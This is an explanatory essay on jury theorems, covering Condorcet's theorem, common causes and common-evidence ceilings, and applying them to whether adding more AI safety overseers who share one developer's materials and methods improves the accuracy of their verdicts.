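# Jury theorems with common evidence and the limit on adding more AI overseers

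## Condorcet's jury theorem and the independence it needs

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns groups that settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote. If each member is right more often than wrong, and the members are right or wrong independently of one another, then a larger group is right more often than a smaller one, and a very large group is almost certain to be right. Political philosophers have used the theorem mainly in arguments for democracy. Because a single overseer may be wrong about whether an AI system is dangerous, the theorem also bears on how much safer it is to ask nine overseers instead of one.

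An overseer here is any body that judges whether an AI system is safe enough. Some are government institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute has spent three years testing the most capable models and does not seek to impose requirements on developers, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays reports that the two companies would not give the institute access to their new models. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is a tiny division of the Commerce Department that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Other overseers are private. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and *OpenAI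 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the research organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR among them. Auditors and regulators do similar work with different powers.

### The theorem and its numbers

In the model behind the theorem, the *state* is the fact that makes a verdict correct, which here is whether the AI system is dangerous or safe. Each judge gives one *verdict*, "dangerous" or "safe". A judge's *competence* is the probability that the verdict matches the state, and the group's decision is the verdict that more than half of the judges give. (An odd number of judges rules out ties.) Real overseers write long reports and attach conditions, so one word per overseer is a drastic simplification, though the final choice, to release or not, can be nearly that simple. The model also assumes that there is a correct answer before anyone votes. If two overseers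 mean different things by "dangerous", they are answering different questions, and no theorem about majorities applies to them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states Condorcet's theorem in modern notation. The premises are that every judge has the same competence *p*, that *p* exceeds 1/2, and that the events "judge 1 is correct", "judge 2 is correct" and so on are independent. Under these premises, the probability of a correct majority rises with the number of judges and tends to 1 as that number grows without limit.

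With a competence of 0.7, three judges reach a correct majority with probability 0.784. All three are right with probability 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 0.441. Five judges reach 0.837 and nine reach 0.901, so nine judges who each err three times in ten err together about one time in ten. The result depends heavily on how good the judges are to begin with:

| Competence of each judge | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | 25 judges |
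|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.733 | 0.846 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.980 | over 0.999 |

To see why accuracy rises, start with 2*m* + 1 judges and add two more. The newcomers rescue a wrong majority only if exactly *m* of the old judges were right and both newcomers are right. They spoil a correct majority only if exactly *m* + 1 of the old judges were right and both newcomers are wrong. The probability of a rescue minus the probability of a spoiling comes to

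C × [*p*(1 − *p*)]^(*m*+1) × (2*p* − 1),

where C is the number of ways of choosing *m* judges out of 2*m* + 1. This is positive whenever *p* exceeds 1/2. At a competence of 0.7 the step from one judge to three adds 0.084, and the next three steps add 0.053, 0.037 and 0.027. The gains shrink but never reach zero. If *p* is below 1/2 the last factor turns negative and every added pair makes matters worse: nine judges with a competence of 0.4 reach the right answer with a probability of only 0.267.

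The conclusion about very large groups has a shorter proof, by the law of large numbers. Suppose *n* judges are independent and each is right with the same probability *p*, greater than 1/2. The share of judges who are right has an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so it tends to be closer to *p* as *n* grows. For the majority to be wrong, the share must fall below 1/2, which is at least *p* − 1/2 away from its average. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how likely a quantity is to be far from its average, the probability of this is at most *p*(1 − *p*) / [*n*(*p* − 1/2)²]. For a competence of 0.7 the bound is 5.25/*n*. This bound is loose (for 25 judges it is 21%, while the true probability of error is under 2%), but it goes to zero as *n* grows, which is enough to prove the conclusion.

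This proof uses independence only in the formula for the variance. If the judges' errors are positively correlated, the share of correct verdicts may not settle near *p*, no matter how many judges vote.

### Judges who do not influence one another

In debates about AI oversight, "independent" usually means free from outside pressure, which differs from Condorcet's meaning. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, described complaints that some evaluators, including individuals at METR, have close ties to the companies they would be policing, and METR's reply that it takes no funding from frontier labs. According to PBS News in *AP sources* (2026), staff at the American center began reporting informally to a White House office, which raised a similar worry. Pressure can make an overseer less accurate, and pressure from one source can bias several overseers in the same direction,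 but nine overseers with no ties to anyone could still violate Condorcet's premise.

In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish two further senses of independence. Judges are *causally* independent if no judge's verdict influences another's. A secret ballot is one way to ensure this. Verdicts are *probabilistically* independent if learning one of them does not change the probability of another. Condorcet's theorem needs probabilistic independence, and either kind of independence can hold without the other.

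The jury theorem can tolerate some causal influence between judges. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, reviews a model in which each judge copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise decides alone, with competence *p*. The majority's probability of being right still approaches 1 as the group grows if the probability of copying is below 1 − 1/(2*p*), or about 0.29 for a competence of 0.7, because each of the other judges is then more likely right than wrong even when the leader is wrong. If the probability of copying is above that threshold, the majority in a large group is almost always wrong when the leader is.

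Two judges who have never met can still tend to be right or wrong together, because something else affects them both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to assume that judges are probabilistically independent just because they never influence one another.

### Common causes and how to draw them

The general principle comes from the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) states it exactly. Suppose two events A and B occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, so that P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B), and neither causes the other. Then an earlier event C makes each of them more likely and *screens off* A from B, meaning that once an observer knows whether C happened, learning about A doesn't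 help them predict B. In symbols, P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C), and the same equation holds when C is absent.

Reichenbach illustrated a common cause with two actors in a theatre troupe who often fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurant. Suppose the food is tainted on one night in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after eating tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Each actor is then ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights (0.17 squared). Instead, both are ill on 7.3% of nights, even though neither infects the other. The same arithmetic applies if the actors are two overseers, the tainted food is a faulty test report that both read, and falling ill is giving a wrong verdict. Each overseer errs 17% of the time, and they err together two and a half times as often as they would if their errors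 were independent.

A causal diagram shows such structures clearly. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a cause to whatever it directly affects. The arrows may not form a loop. One variable is a cause of another if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second, and a *common cause* is a cause of two or more judges' verdicts. The parental Markov condition connects the arrows to probabilities by requiring that a variable be independent, given its direct causes, of everything it does not affect. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, explain the condition with a flu that can produce a sore throat and a fever. The diagram has an arrow from the flu to each symptom and none between the symptoms. A patient with a sore throat is more likely to have the flu and hence more likely to have a fever. But once a doctor knows whether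 the patient has the flu, the sore throat gives no further information about the fever.

Removing the correlation requires holding every common cause fixed. If the two actors had also shared an unheated coach, knowing that the food was safe would not remove the correlation between their illnesses.

Philosophers dispute whether Reichenbach's principle holds everywhere. The best-known difficulty is entangled particles in quantum mechanics. Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process yields a useful chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant exactly when it yields the chemical. Starting the process is the common cause, but it does not screen off the chemical from the pollutant, because given the start, the two occur together with probability 0.8, where independence would give 0.64. Clark Glymour replied that there are no such factories. The dispute has little bearing on overseers,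 because the calculation for the theatre troupe uses only probability theory and does not rest on the principle. The principle is needed only for the further assumption that the verdicts are independent once every common cause is fixed. That assumption is mild when people work separately and base their verdicts on reports and test results.

### What an observer holds fixed

Dietrich and Spiekermann use diagrams to define precisely what it might mean for verdicts to be independent. Their definitions differ in how much an observer already knows when asking whether one verdict gives information about another.

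*Unconditional independence* means that the votes are independent for an observer who knows nothing beforehand. It fails in an ordinary trial whenever the jurors are better than chance. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely and each juror votes correctly with probability 0.7. Before anyone votes, the second juror has a probability of 0.5 of voting "guilty". After the first juror votes "guilty", that probability rises to 0.58, because the first vote is evidence of guilt and guilt makes a second "guilty" vote more likely. There is no reason to want to remove this correlation, since it comes from the jurors' ability to track the truth.

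Condorcet's premise is slightly different because it concerns the events of being right, which are independent in this example. They stop being independent when one state is easier to recognise than the other, which Dietrich and Spiekermann consider the normal situation in their handbook chapter. Suppose overseers recognise a dangerous system with probability 0.9 and a safe one with probability 0.6, and both kinds of system are equally common. Each overseer is then right with probability 0.75. If these events were independent, two overseers would both be right with probability 0.5625, but the actual probability is 0.585. It is higher because one overseer being right makes it more likely that the system was of the easier kind.

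Opinions can be unconditionally independent in some realistic settings. *Independent Opinions?* describes an intelligence agency that knows two suspects will hold a secret meeting if and only if both leave home at noon. One agent watches each house, and the agents cannot communicate. If the suspects' movements are unrelated, so are the agents' opinions. Similarly, an AI system might be dangerous only if it can help to build a weapon *and* its safeguards fail. One overseer could test the ability and another the safeguards, each guessing from its own test whether the system is dangerous. But Condorcet's theorem needs the agents to be correct independently, and independent opinions of this kind don't ensure that. Suppose each agent says "yes" half of the time, and the meeting takes place exactly when both say "yes". Each agent is then right with probability 3/4, but both are right with probability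 1/2, whereas independent correctness would give 9/16.

Verdicts meet the condition of *state-conditional independence* if, for someone who already knows whether the system is dangerous or safe, one overseer's verdict gives no further information about another's. Modern statements of Condorcet's theorem usually rest on this condition because, once the state is fixed, independent verdicts are also independent successes and failures. Dietrich and Spiekermann show that the condition holds if no verdict influences another and the state is the only common cause of the verdicts. Dietrich and List describe a case that would meet this demanding requirement, in which each juror views the crime scene from a different position and obtains a separate item of evidence, and every new juror brings a new item. The AI equivalent would be overseers who each design and run their own tests, with flaws that do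 not coincide.

Even trivial influences violate the independence condition. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, sunshine makes jurors lenient. An observer who knows that the defendant is innocent and hears the first juror say "innocent" can infer that the sun is probably out and that the second juror will probably be lenient too. The effect can be very small. Suppose jurors convict a guilty defendant with probability 0.8 on dull days and 0.6 on sunny ones, and both kinds of day are equally common. Two jurors are then both right with probability 0.50, rather than the 0.49 that independence would give. A body of evidence that can mislead every juror at once is a more serious problem.

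*Common-cause-conditional independence*, the easiest of the three conditions to defend, means that verdicts are independent given everything that affects more than one juror. If a crime leaves fingerprints and the jurors see them, the causal diagram runs from the state to the fingerprints and from the fingerprints to each verdict. Once the fingerprints are known, another juror's verdict does not help predict a juror's verdict, and the state does not help either, because it affects the jurors only through the evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that this condition holds whenever no verdict influences another and the probabilities satisfy the parental Markov condition.

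Holding the evidence fixed makes the independence premise defensible, but Condorcet's competence premise may then fail. If the evidence is misleading, the probability that a juror is right *given that evidence* may be well below one half. Another technical problem is that the state need not be among the common causes. A defendant's purchase of cyanide, for example, makes jurors suspect murder and also makes the murder easier to commit, so it influences both the verdicts and the state. For such cases Dietrich and Spiekermann also hold the state fixed, and call the result problem-conditional independence.

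### The eleventh judge

Dietrich and List offer a test of the classical condition, state-conditional independence. An outside observer knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors have all voted "not guilty". The condition holds only if these votes don't change the observer's prediction of the eleventh vote. Almost anyone would change the prediction, though, because ten wrong votes suggest that something in the shared evidence is badly misleading, and the eleventh juror is about to vote on the same evidence.

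Learning that one juror was wrong can greatly raise the probability that another is wrong. Suppose the evidence points to the truth in 80% of cases, and each juror independently reads it the way it points with probability 0.9. A randomly chosen juror is then wrong with probability 0.26. That probability rises to 0.65 if one other juror is known to have been wrong, and to 0.90 if ten are. After ten wrong votes, the evidence is almost certainly misleading, in which case the eleventh juror can vote correctly only by misreading it.

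Ten errors in a row might also convince an observer that the jurors are less competent than their reputation suggests, which would change the forecast for the eleventh. Condorcet's theorem takes competence as known, so a fair test of independence has to do the same. If the forecast still changes, the verdicts have some common cause besides the state, but the test does not identify it. The cause might be the evidence, training that all the jurors share, or the heat in the room.

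Suppose nine overseers in nine countries examine the same AI system. They do not know of one another's work, they deliver their verdicts under seal, and no government or company pressures them, so they are about as causally independent as they could be. However, all nine work from what the developer has supplied. If the system is dangerous and eight overseers have cleared it, Condorcet's premises imply that the ninth, with a competence of 0.7, would still detect the danger with probability 0.7. A sensible observer would put the chance much lower, suspecting that the developer's tests missed the danger or that the version supplied did not show it. Past practice gives some grounds for this suspicion. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are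 necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that until recently such tests often used only the final version, shortly before its public release. A danger that arises earlier, while the company is using the system internally, could escape all nine overseers in the same way.

The forecast would change less if the ninth overseer had used evidence the other eight had not, such as records of how the system behaved inside the company. The figure of 0.901 does not apply to nine overseers who share one set of materials, and adding more overseers who share it would not bring certainty. Dietrich and List prove that the accuracy of a majority judging common evidence levels off, at best, at the reliability of that evidence.

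## The limit when all judges see the same evidence

Dietrich and List start from two imaginary juries. In case A, each new juror brings a new item of evidence, and the jury can satisfy Condorcet's premises only if the supply of independent items never runs out. In case B, all jurors review the same evidence, presented in the courtroom, and adding jurors does not add evidence. Dietrich and List argue that most real juries, and many committees and expert panels, belong to case B. The law requires this of juries, because rules of evidence forbid jurors to use what they learned elsewhere. No such rule binds the overseers of AI systems, but nine overseers who all work from one developer's safety report and test access are also in case B.

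### From the state to the evidence to the verdicts

The causal diagram for case B has the same shape as the one for the fingerprints, but the whole body of evidence replaces the fingerprints. The judges therefore learn about the state only through its effects on the evidence. "Evidence" is meant broadly here. In a trial, it includes the testimony, the defendant's smile and whatever the jurors say to one another. For an AI system, it would include the developer's documents and test results, and anything the overseers notice while using the version supplied to them.

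The *ideal reading* of the evidence is the verdict that a perfectly competent observer would reach from it without knowing the true state. This reading can be false. In an example from Dietrich and List, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, and the person has no alibi, so the ideal observer wrongly votes "guilty". Evidence is *misleading* when its ideal reading is false, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. For example, a dangerous AI system leaves misleading evidence if it behaves well in every test because no test covered the dangerous ability.

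Write X for the state, E for the evidence, V₁, …, Vₙ for the verdicts and f(*e*) for the ideal reading of a particular body of evidence *e*. The model then rests on three assumptions:

- Common signal: for someone who knows the evidence, learning the state does not change the probabilities of the verdicts. In symbols, P(V₁, …, Vₙ | E, X) = P(V₁, …, Vₙ | E).
- Independence given the evidence: for each *e*, the joint probability of the verdicts given E = *e* is the product of their separate probabilities given E = *e*.
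- Competence given the evidence: for every possible *e*, each judge's verdict matches f(*e*) with the same probability *p*ₑ, and *p*ₑ exceeds 1/2.

Dietrich and List prove that common signal and independence are together equivalent to the parental Markov condition for this diagram, so accepting the diagram means accepting both. Competence must be assumed separately. The probability *p*ₑ is a judge's *reading competence*, which measures skill at interpreting evidence, not success at finding the truth. It may vary with the evidence. The paper uses illustrative values of 0.95 for an overwhelming case and 0.55 for a confusing one.

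The common signal assumption is easy to violate. If an engineer tells one overseer about a failure that the safety report omits, the model no longer fits unless the other overseers hear of it too. It matters less whether the state causes the evidence or the evidence causes the state. Like the defendant's purchase of cyanide, a developer's decision to train a system on virology papers is both evidence of danger and a cause of it. The results still hold in such cases as long as the verdicts depend on the state only through the evidence.

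### What makes a reading ideal

Dietrich and List wrote in a 2002 draft that the notion of an ideal observer is partly normative. Their ideal observer knows how likely each body of evidence is if the defendant is guilty and if the defendant is innocent. The observer starts from a prior probability of guilt, uses Bayes's theorem to update it on the evidence, and votes "guilty" if the result passes a threshold. Someone has to choose the prior and the threshold, because the evidence doesn't determine either. A criminal court sets the threshold close to 1, while an overseer who fears a catastrophe might want it close to 0.

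Suppose a system's test results can be alarming, mixed or reassuring. Dangerous systems produce these results with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and safe systems with probabilities 0.05, 0.30 and 0.65. The two kinds of system are equally common, so a system with mixed results has a 40% probability of being dangerous. An observer who objects only when the probability of danger is above 50% treats mixed results as safe, and correctly judges 70% of dangerous systems and 95% of safe ones. An observer who objects when it is above 20% treats mixed results as dangerous, and correctly judges 90% of dangerous systems and 65% of safe ones.

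The reliability of a safety report therefore depends on the judges' prior and threshold as well as on the report itself. The theorem still holds for any prior and threshold that the judges share. If one institute objects at a 5% probability of danger and another at 50%, their majority has no single ideal reading to approach, but a more general bound, derived below, still limits it.

### Judges who read only part of the file

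Few overseers will read everything a developer sends. The model allows for this, because it requires only that judges take their evidence from the common pool. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) models such partial readers. Each judge draws a fixed number of items at random from the pool and votes for the side that more of them favour. If five of nine items favour "dangerous" and each judge draws three, a judge votes "dangerous" with probability 50/84, or about 0.6. Partial reading therefore acts like imperfect reading competence.

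Bauer and Haret prove that if each judge draws an odd number of items, the accuracy of the initial majority tends to 1 as the group grows. However, their model defines the correct answer as the side with more items in the whole pool, so the pool cannot mislead. When judges rely on a developer's file, which can be misleading, the majority converges only to the ideal reading of that file. Discussion lets judges share items but adds no new ones, and it can do harm partway through. In one of their examples, a dissenter discloses two items and turns a correct majority of two to one into a unanimous error.

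Assuming random draws is optimistic. If almost every overseer skips the same decisive appendix, most of them will misread that body of evidence. The competence assumption then fails for that evidence, and the limit may be even lower.

### The theorem and its proof

The *reliability of the evidence*, *c*, is the probability that the ideal reading is true, given the state. The probability that the evidence of a dangerous system points to danger is *c*(dangerous), and the probability that the evidence of a safe system points to safety is *c*(safe). Under the three assumptions, Dietrich and List prove that as the group grows, the probability that the majority matches the ideal reading tends to 1 in either state. The probability that the majority is right therefore tends to *c*(dangerous) if the system is dangerous and to *c*(safe) if it is safe.

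To prove this, fix one body of evidence *e* and let the number of judges, *n*, be odd. Given *e*, the verdicts are independent and each matches the ideal reading, f(*e*), with probability *p*ₑ above 1/2. Condorcet's argument therefore applies with "matches the ideal reading" in place of "is correct". Replacing *p* with *p*ₑ in the earlier bound from Chebyshev's inequality shows that the probability that the majority departs from f(*e*) goes to zero as *n* grows. By the common signal assumption, also conditioning on the state doesn't change this probability.

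For a fixed state, the probability that the majority departs from the ideal reading is an average of the probabilities for each body of evidence the state might produce. Each of these probabilities goes to zero as the number of judges grows. If there are finitely many bodies of evidence, the average goes to zero too. If there are infinitely many, some may have a *p*ₑ so close to 1/2 that convergence is very slow. The average still goes to zero by the dominated convergence theorem, a standard result about limits of averages, which applies because no probability exceeds 1.

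When the majority agrees with the ideal reading, either both are right or both are wrong. Their probabilities of being right therefore differ by at most the probability that they disagree, which goes to zero. The ideal reading is right with probability *c* for the state in question, so the probability that the majority is right tends to *c*.

The two values of *c* can differ widely. Suppose a set of tests rarely raises a false alarm but misses a fifth of dangerous systems, so that *c*(safe) is 0.98 and *c*(dangerous) is 0.8. If one system in ten is dangerous, a very large panel is right 96% of the time but clears one in five of the dangerous systems.

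### Nine overseers and one safety report

If reading competence is the same number *p* for every body of evidence, there is a simple formula for groups of any size. Let M be the probability of a correct majority in Condorcet's model, for the same number of judges with competence *p*. Here M is the probability that the majority matches the ideal reading. The majority is right if it matches a true reading or departs from a false one, so its accuracy is

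*c*M + (1 − *c*)(1 − M).

Suppose that several overseers judge an AI system from one developer's materials, and that the ideal reading of these materials is true nine times in ten, whether the system is dangerous or safe. The accuracy of the majority is then 0.1 + 0.8M:

| Number of overseers | *p* = 0.7, Condorcet's model | *p* = 0.7, common evidence | *p* = 0.9, Condorcet's model | *p* = 0.9, common evidence |
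|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.660 | 0.900 | 0.820 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.727 | 0.972 | 0.878 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.770 | 0.991 | 0.893 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.821 | 0.999 | 0.899 |
| 25 | 0.983 | 0.886 | over 0.999 | 0.900 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

As overseers are added, the group's accuracy approaches a *ceiling* of 0.9 but does not pass it. If each overseer has a reading competence of 0.7, going from one to nine raises the group's accuracy by 16 percentage points. A single overseer with a competence of 0.9 does about as well as those nine. Once there are five overseers with a competence of 0.9, adding any number of others can raise accuracy by less than one point, and only better evidence would raise it further.

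A regulator who looked only at overseers' track records would overestimate how reliable their majority is. Overseers with a reading competence of 0.9 are right 82% of the time. If five of them were independent in Condorcet's sense, their majority would err about 4% of the time, but it errs 11% of the time.

If *c* is below 1/2 for one of the states, adding judges makes the majority less accurate in that state. Suppose that tests reveal a danger in only 30% of the systems that have it. A single overseer with a reading competence of 0.7 objects to 42% of these systems, partly by misreading reassuring results. A majority of nine such overseers objects to only 34%, because it makes fewer reading mistakes of every kind, including those that lead to correct objections.

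The formula also assumes that all judges read equally well. Dietrich and List note that the limit stays the same if competence differs between judges, as long as the average competence stays above 1/2 in the long run. However, adding judges then no longer always improves accuracy on the way to the limit. If two overseers with a reading competence of 0.6 join one with 0.9, the probability that the majority matches the ideal reading falls from 0.9 to 0.792. With *c* at 0.9, accuracy falls from 0.82 to 0.73. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if the competence of newcomers falls towards 1/2 fast enough, the reliability of the majority can also fall as low as 1/2.

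### Whether another procedure can do better

Overseers need not decide by majority vote. They might weight votes by past performance, debate until they agree, or refer hard cases to a senior body. The evidence still limits how accurate they can be. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a short argument about groups of AI agents that applies to any panel. A single observer with the same evidence could imitate whatever the panel does with it, using dice to reproduce the panel's chance errors, and would be right exactly as often. So the best decision that anyone could make from the evidence is at least as accurate as the panel's.

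The bound itself takes a few lines. For a body of evidence *e*, let *q* be the probability that the system is dangerous given *e*, and let *d* be the probability that the procedure returns "dangerous" given *e*. Because the outcome depends on the state only through the evidence, the procedure is right, given *e*, with probability

*dq* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*).

This is a weighted average of *q* and 1 − *q*, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. Averaging that larger value over all bodies of evidence gives an upper bound on the accuracy of any procedure. A reader who always names the more probable state reaches this bound. In the example with alarming, mixed and reassuring results, the bound is 82.5%.

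The argument doesn't assume that judges are competent or independent, and it doesn't mention an ideal reading. It therefore covers overseers who disagree about thresholds, copy one another or read badly, and it holds even when one kind of error matters more than the other. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, apply a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the 1950s. A signal is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce it from the other by adding noise, without observing the state again. Blackwell showed that no decision-maker, whatever the stakes, does better with a garbled signal than with the original. Zhang and colleagues prove that the outcomes of voting and debate are garblings of the participants' combined information.

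However, the bound compares a panel with a judge who uses the evidence perfectly, and real judges miss much of a long file. Tran and Kiela allow that when a single agent uses its material poorly enough, several agents may recover more of the content, though never more than the material contains. This is the gain from 0.66 towards 0.9 in the table.

A better voting rule can also bring a group closer to the bound. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how many others would agree with them. Most said yes and expected almost everyone to agree. The minority who said no, probably because they knew that the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be outnumbered. As a result, "no" received more votes than people had predicted. The proposed rule chooses the "surprisingly popular"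 answer, meaning the one that gets more votes than predicted. Over 490 questions, it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting.

In the Philadelphia case, most people lacked a fact that some of the group had, so the competence assumption failed and the majority chose an answer that the group's combined knowledge did not support. Selecting the answer that was more popular than people predicted corrected this error. That method would not help if nobody had the missing fact, and Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the answer best supported by the available evidence may be wrong when that evidence is incomplete or misleading.

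### Blocking a release on a single objection

A cautious authority might block a system if any overseer objects. Suppose there are nine overseers, each with a reading competence of 0.7, and the evidence has a reliability of 0.9 in both states. A dangerous system gets through only if all nine clear it. When the evidence points to danger, the probability that all nine misread it is about 2 in 100,000. When the evidence is misleading, each overseer clears the system with probability 0.7, and all nine do so with probability 0.04. The authority therefore blocks 99.6% of dangerous systems, compared with 90% for a majority vote of a very large group. But it also blocks 96.4% of safe systems. If safe and dangerous systems are equally common, its decisions are right 52% of the time.

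This does not contradict the bound, which limits overall accuracy, not accuracy in one state. An authority could stop every dangerous system by blocking everything without reading the evidence, and the single-objection rule comes close to that. The additional dangerous systems it stops are ones with reassuring evidence that somebody misread, and reassuring evidence is nine times as common among safe systems. In effect, the authority follows the ideal reading and then blocks, at random, 96% of the systems that reading would clear. For each additional percentage point of dangerous systems it blocks, it also blocks nine more percentage points of safe ones. Better readers lower the share of dangerous systems blocked, to 96.1% with a competence of 0.9 and 90% with perfect readers.

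*The Architecture of Economic Systems* finds a similar trade-off when organisations choose between projects. It compares hierarchies with polyarchies, where authority is spread out. If individual judgement is equally good in both, hierarchies reject more of the good projects and polyarchies accept more of the bad ones.

There is a better case for counting objections when some evidence is harder to read than other evidence. Return to the alarming, mixed and reassuring results, with an ideal observer who objects above a 50% probability of danger. Let reading competence be 0.95 for alarming and reassuring results and 0.55 for mixed ones. Mixed results now split the panel, so a handful of objections suggests that the results were mixed. With nine overseers, different rules then block the following shares:

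| Objections needed to block | Dangerous systems blocked | Safe systems blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 78% | 16% |
| 3 of 9 | 87% | 31% |
| 1 of 9 | 94% | 59% |

The three rules have overall accuracies of 81%, 78% and 67%, all below the bound of 82.5%. An authority that fears a missed danger much more than a false alarm could still sensibly ask for three objections instead of five, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer dangers on the same evidence. Dangerous systems with reassuring results would mostly get through, as they would under a majority vote.

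These figures assume that overseers report what they read in the evidence, but a single-objection rule gives them a reason not to. An overseer's objection changes the outcome only if the other eight have all cleared the system. In the first example, with a competence of 0.7 throughout, eight sincere clearances and one contrary reading would make the odds that the evidence really points to safety about 377 to 1. An overseer who worked this out might suppress the objection.

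Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) found that when conviction requires unanimity and jurors vote strategically, juries may often convict the innocent and acquit the guilty, and the risk of convicting an innocent defendant may grow with the size of the jury. If an AI system is released only when every overseer clears it, the error corresponding to a wrongful conviction is releasing a dangerous system. A reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), extended the analysis to include mistrials and communication between jurors. It identified conditions under which jurors do best to vote sincerely, and showed that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. If a lone objection leads to further tests and a second decision instead of a permanent ban, it resembles a mistrial more than an acquittal.

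## The limit when judges also share methods and circumstances

Dietrich and List assume that each judge is more likely than not to agree with the ideal reading of the evidence, whatever that evidence is. Judges who have all learned the same mistaken theory may violate this assumption, because they tend to misread the same evidence in the same way. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2012), Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a theorem that allows for such shared mistakes. Under this theorem, the accuracy of large groups has a ceiling that can be lower than the reliability of the evidence.

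### Holding the whole problem fixed

In their running example, a government asks a group of economic advisers in late 2007, when the US housing market has started to fall, whether a recession is imminent. The government stops the advisers from communicating and adopts the majority view, but the advisers can still make the same mistake. They may all rely on the same public figures, which make the banks' balance sheets look much healthier than they are. They may all interpret those figures using the same theory, such as that the prices of certain credit default swaps (contracts that insure lenders against default) are only weakly correlated. Bad weather may also give them all headaches and cloud their judgement.

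Only the figures are evidence. The advisers bring the theory to the evidence themselves, and the weather has no bearing on the economy. But the figures, the theory and the weather are all common causes of the verdicts, so any of them can produce correlation. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore define the *problem* that a group faces as the state together with every common cause of the verdicts. The advisers' problem might consist of a coming recession, reassuring figures, a mistaken theory and mild weather. For the overseers of an AI system, the problem would include whether the system is dangerous, the developer's documents and test results, and time pressure from a release date. It would also include any benchmark or threat model (an account of how the system could cause harm) that several overseers share.

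A cause that affects only one judge, such as a bad night's sleep, is not part of the problem. Private causes of this sort are the reason that a verdict can remain uncertain even for an observer who knows the problem. *Problem-conditional independence* means that, for such an observer, one verdict gives no information about another. In symbols, for every problem π,

P(V₁, …, Vₙ | π) = P(V₁ | π) × … × P(Vₙ | π).

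Ten wrong votes changed an observer's forecast for the eleventh juror, but ten wrong votes from advisers would not change the forecast for an eleventh adviser if the observer already knew the figures, the theory and the weather.

The condition fails if one verdict influences another, and it can fail if the verdicts influence the state. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Independent Opinions?* gives the example of a bank run that happens because people predicted it. Similarly, an overseer's objection could make an AI system safer if the developer responds by adding safeguards. "Dangerous" must therefore describe the system as it was when the overseers examined it.

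### Easy problems and hard ones

A judge's *problem-specific competence* is the probability that the judge is right, given the problem. A problem is *easy* if this probability is above 1/2, *hard* if it is below 1/2, and *borderline* if it is exactly 1/2. On a hard problem, something the judges share pushes them toward the wrong answer, so they do worse than if they tossed a coin. Dietrich and Spiekermann count the recession of 2009 as a hard problem, because economists had misleading data and worked with questionable assumptions.

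The theorem assumes that competence *tends to exceed one half*: for any amount *t*, a competence of 1/2 + *t* is at least as probable as a competence of 1/2 − *t*. For example, 0.8 must be at least as probable as 0.2. This premise is weaker than assuming that every problem is easy, which would be rash. The premise also requires all judges to have the same competence on any given problem.

Dietrich and Spiekermann call their result the New Jury Theorem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem. Under problem-conditional independence and the premise about competence, a majority's probability of being right never falls as the (odd) number of judges grows, and it tends to

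P(the problem is easy) + ½ × P(the problem is borderline).

The limit follows from applying Condorcet's argument to one problem at a time. In a large group, the share of right verdicts is close to the judges' competence on that problem, so the majority is almost certainly right if the problem is easy and almost certainly wrong if it is hard. On a borderline problem, the majority of an odd number of judges is as likely to be right as wrong. Averaging over all problems gives the formula. If the economic advisers face easy problems 80% of the time and hard ones 20% of the time, their majority's accuracy approaches 80% as the group grows.

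The argument for the rise puts competence levels into mirror-image pairs. Let M be the probability of a correct majority when each judge has a competence of 1/2 + *t*. By symmetry, it is 1 − M when each has a competence of 1/2 − *t*. If these two levels occur with probabilities *a* and *b*, together they contribute

*a*M + *b*(1 − M) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)M

to the group's accuracy. M grows with the number of judges, as in Condorcet's theorem, so the contribution grows if *a* is larger than *b* and shrinks if it is smaller. The premise about competence ensures that no pair shrinks. The limit itself does not depend on this tendency.

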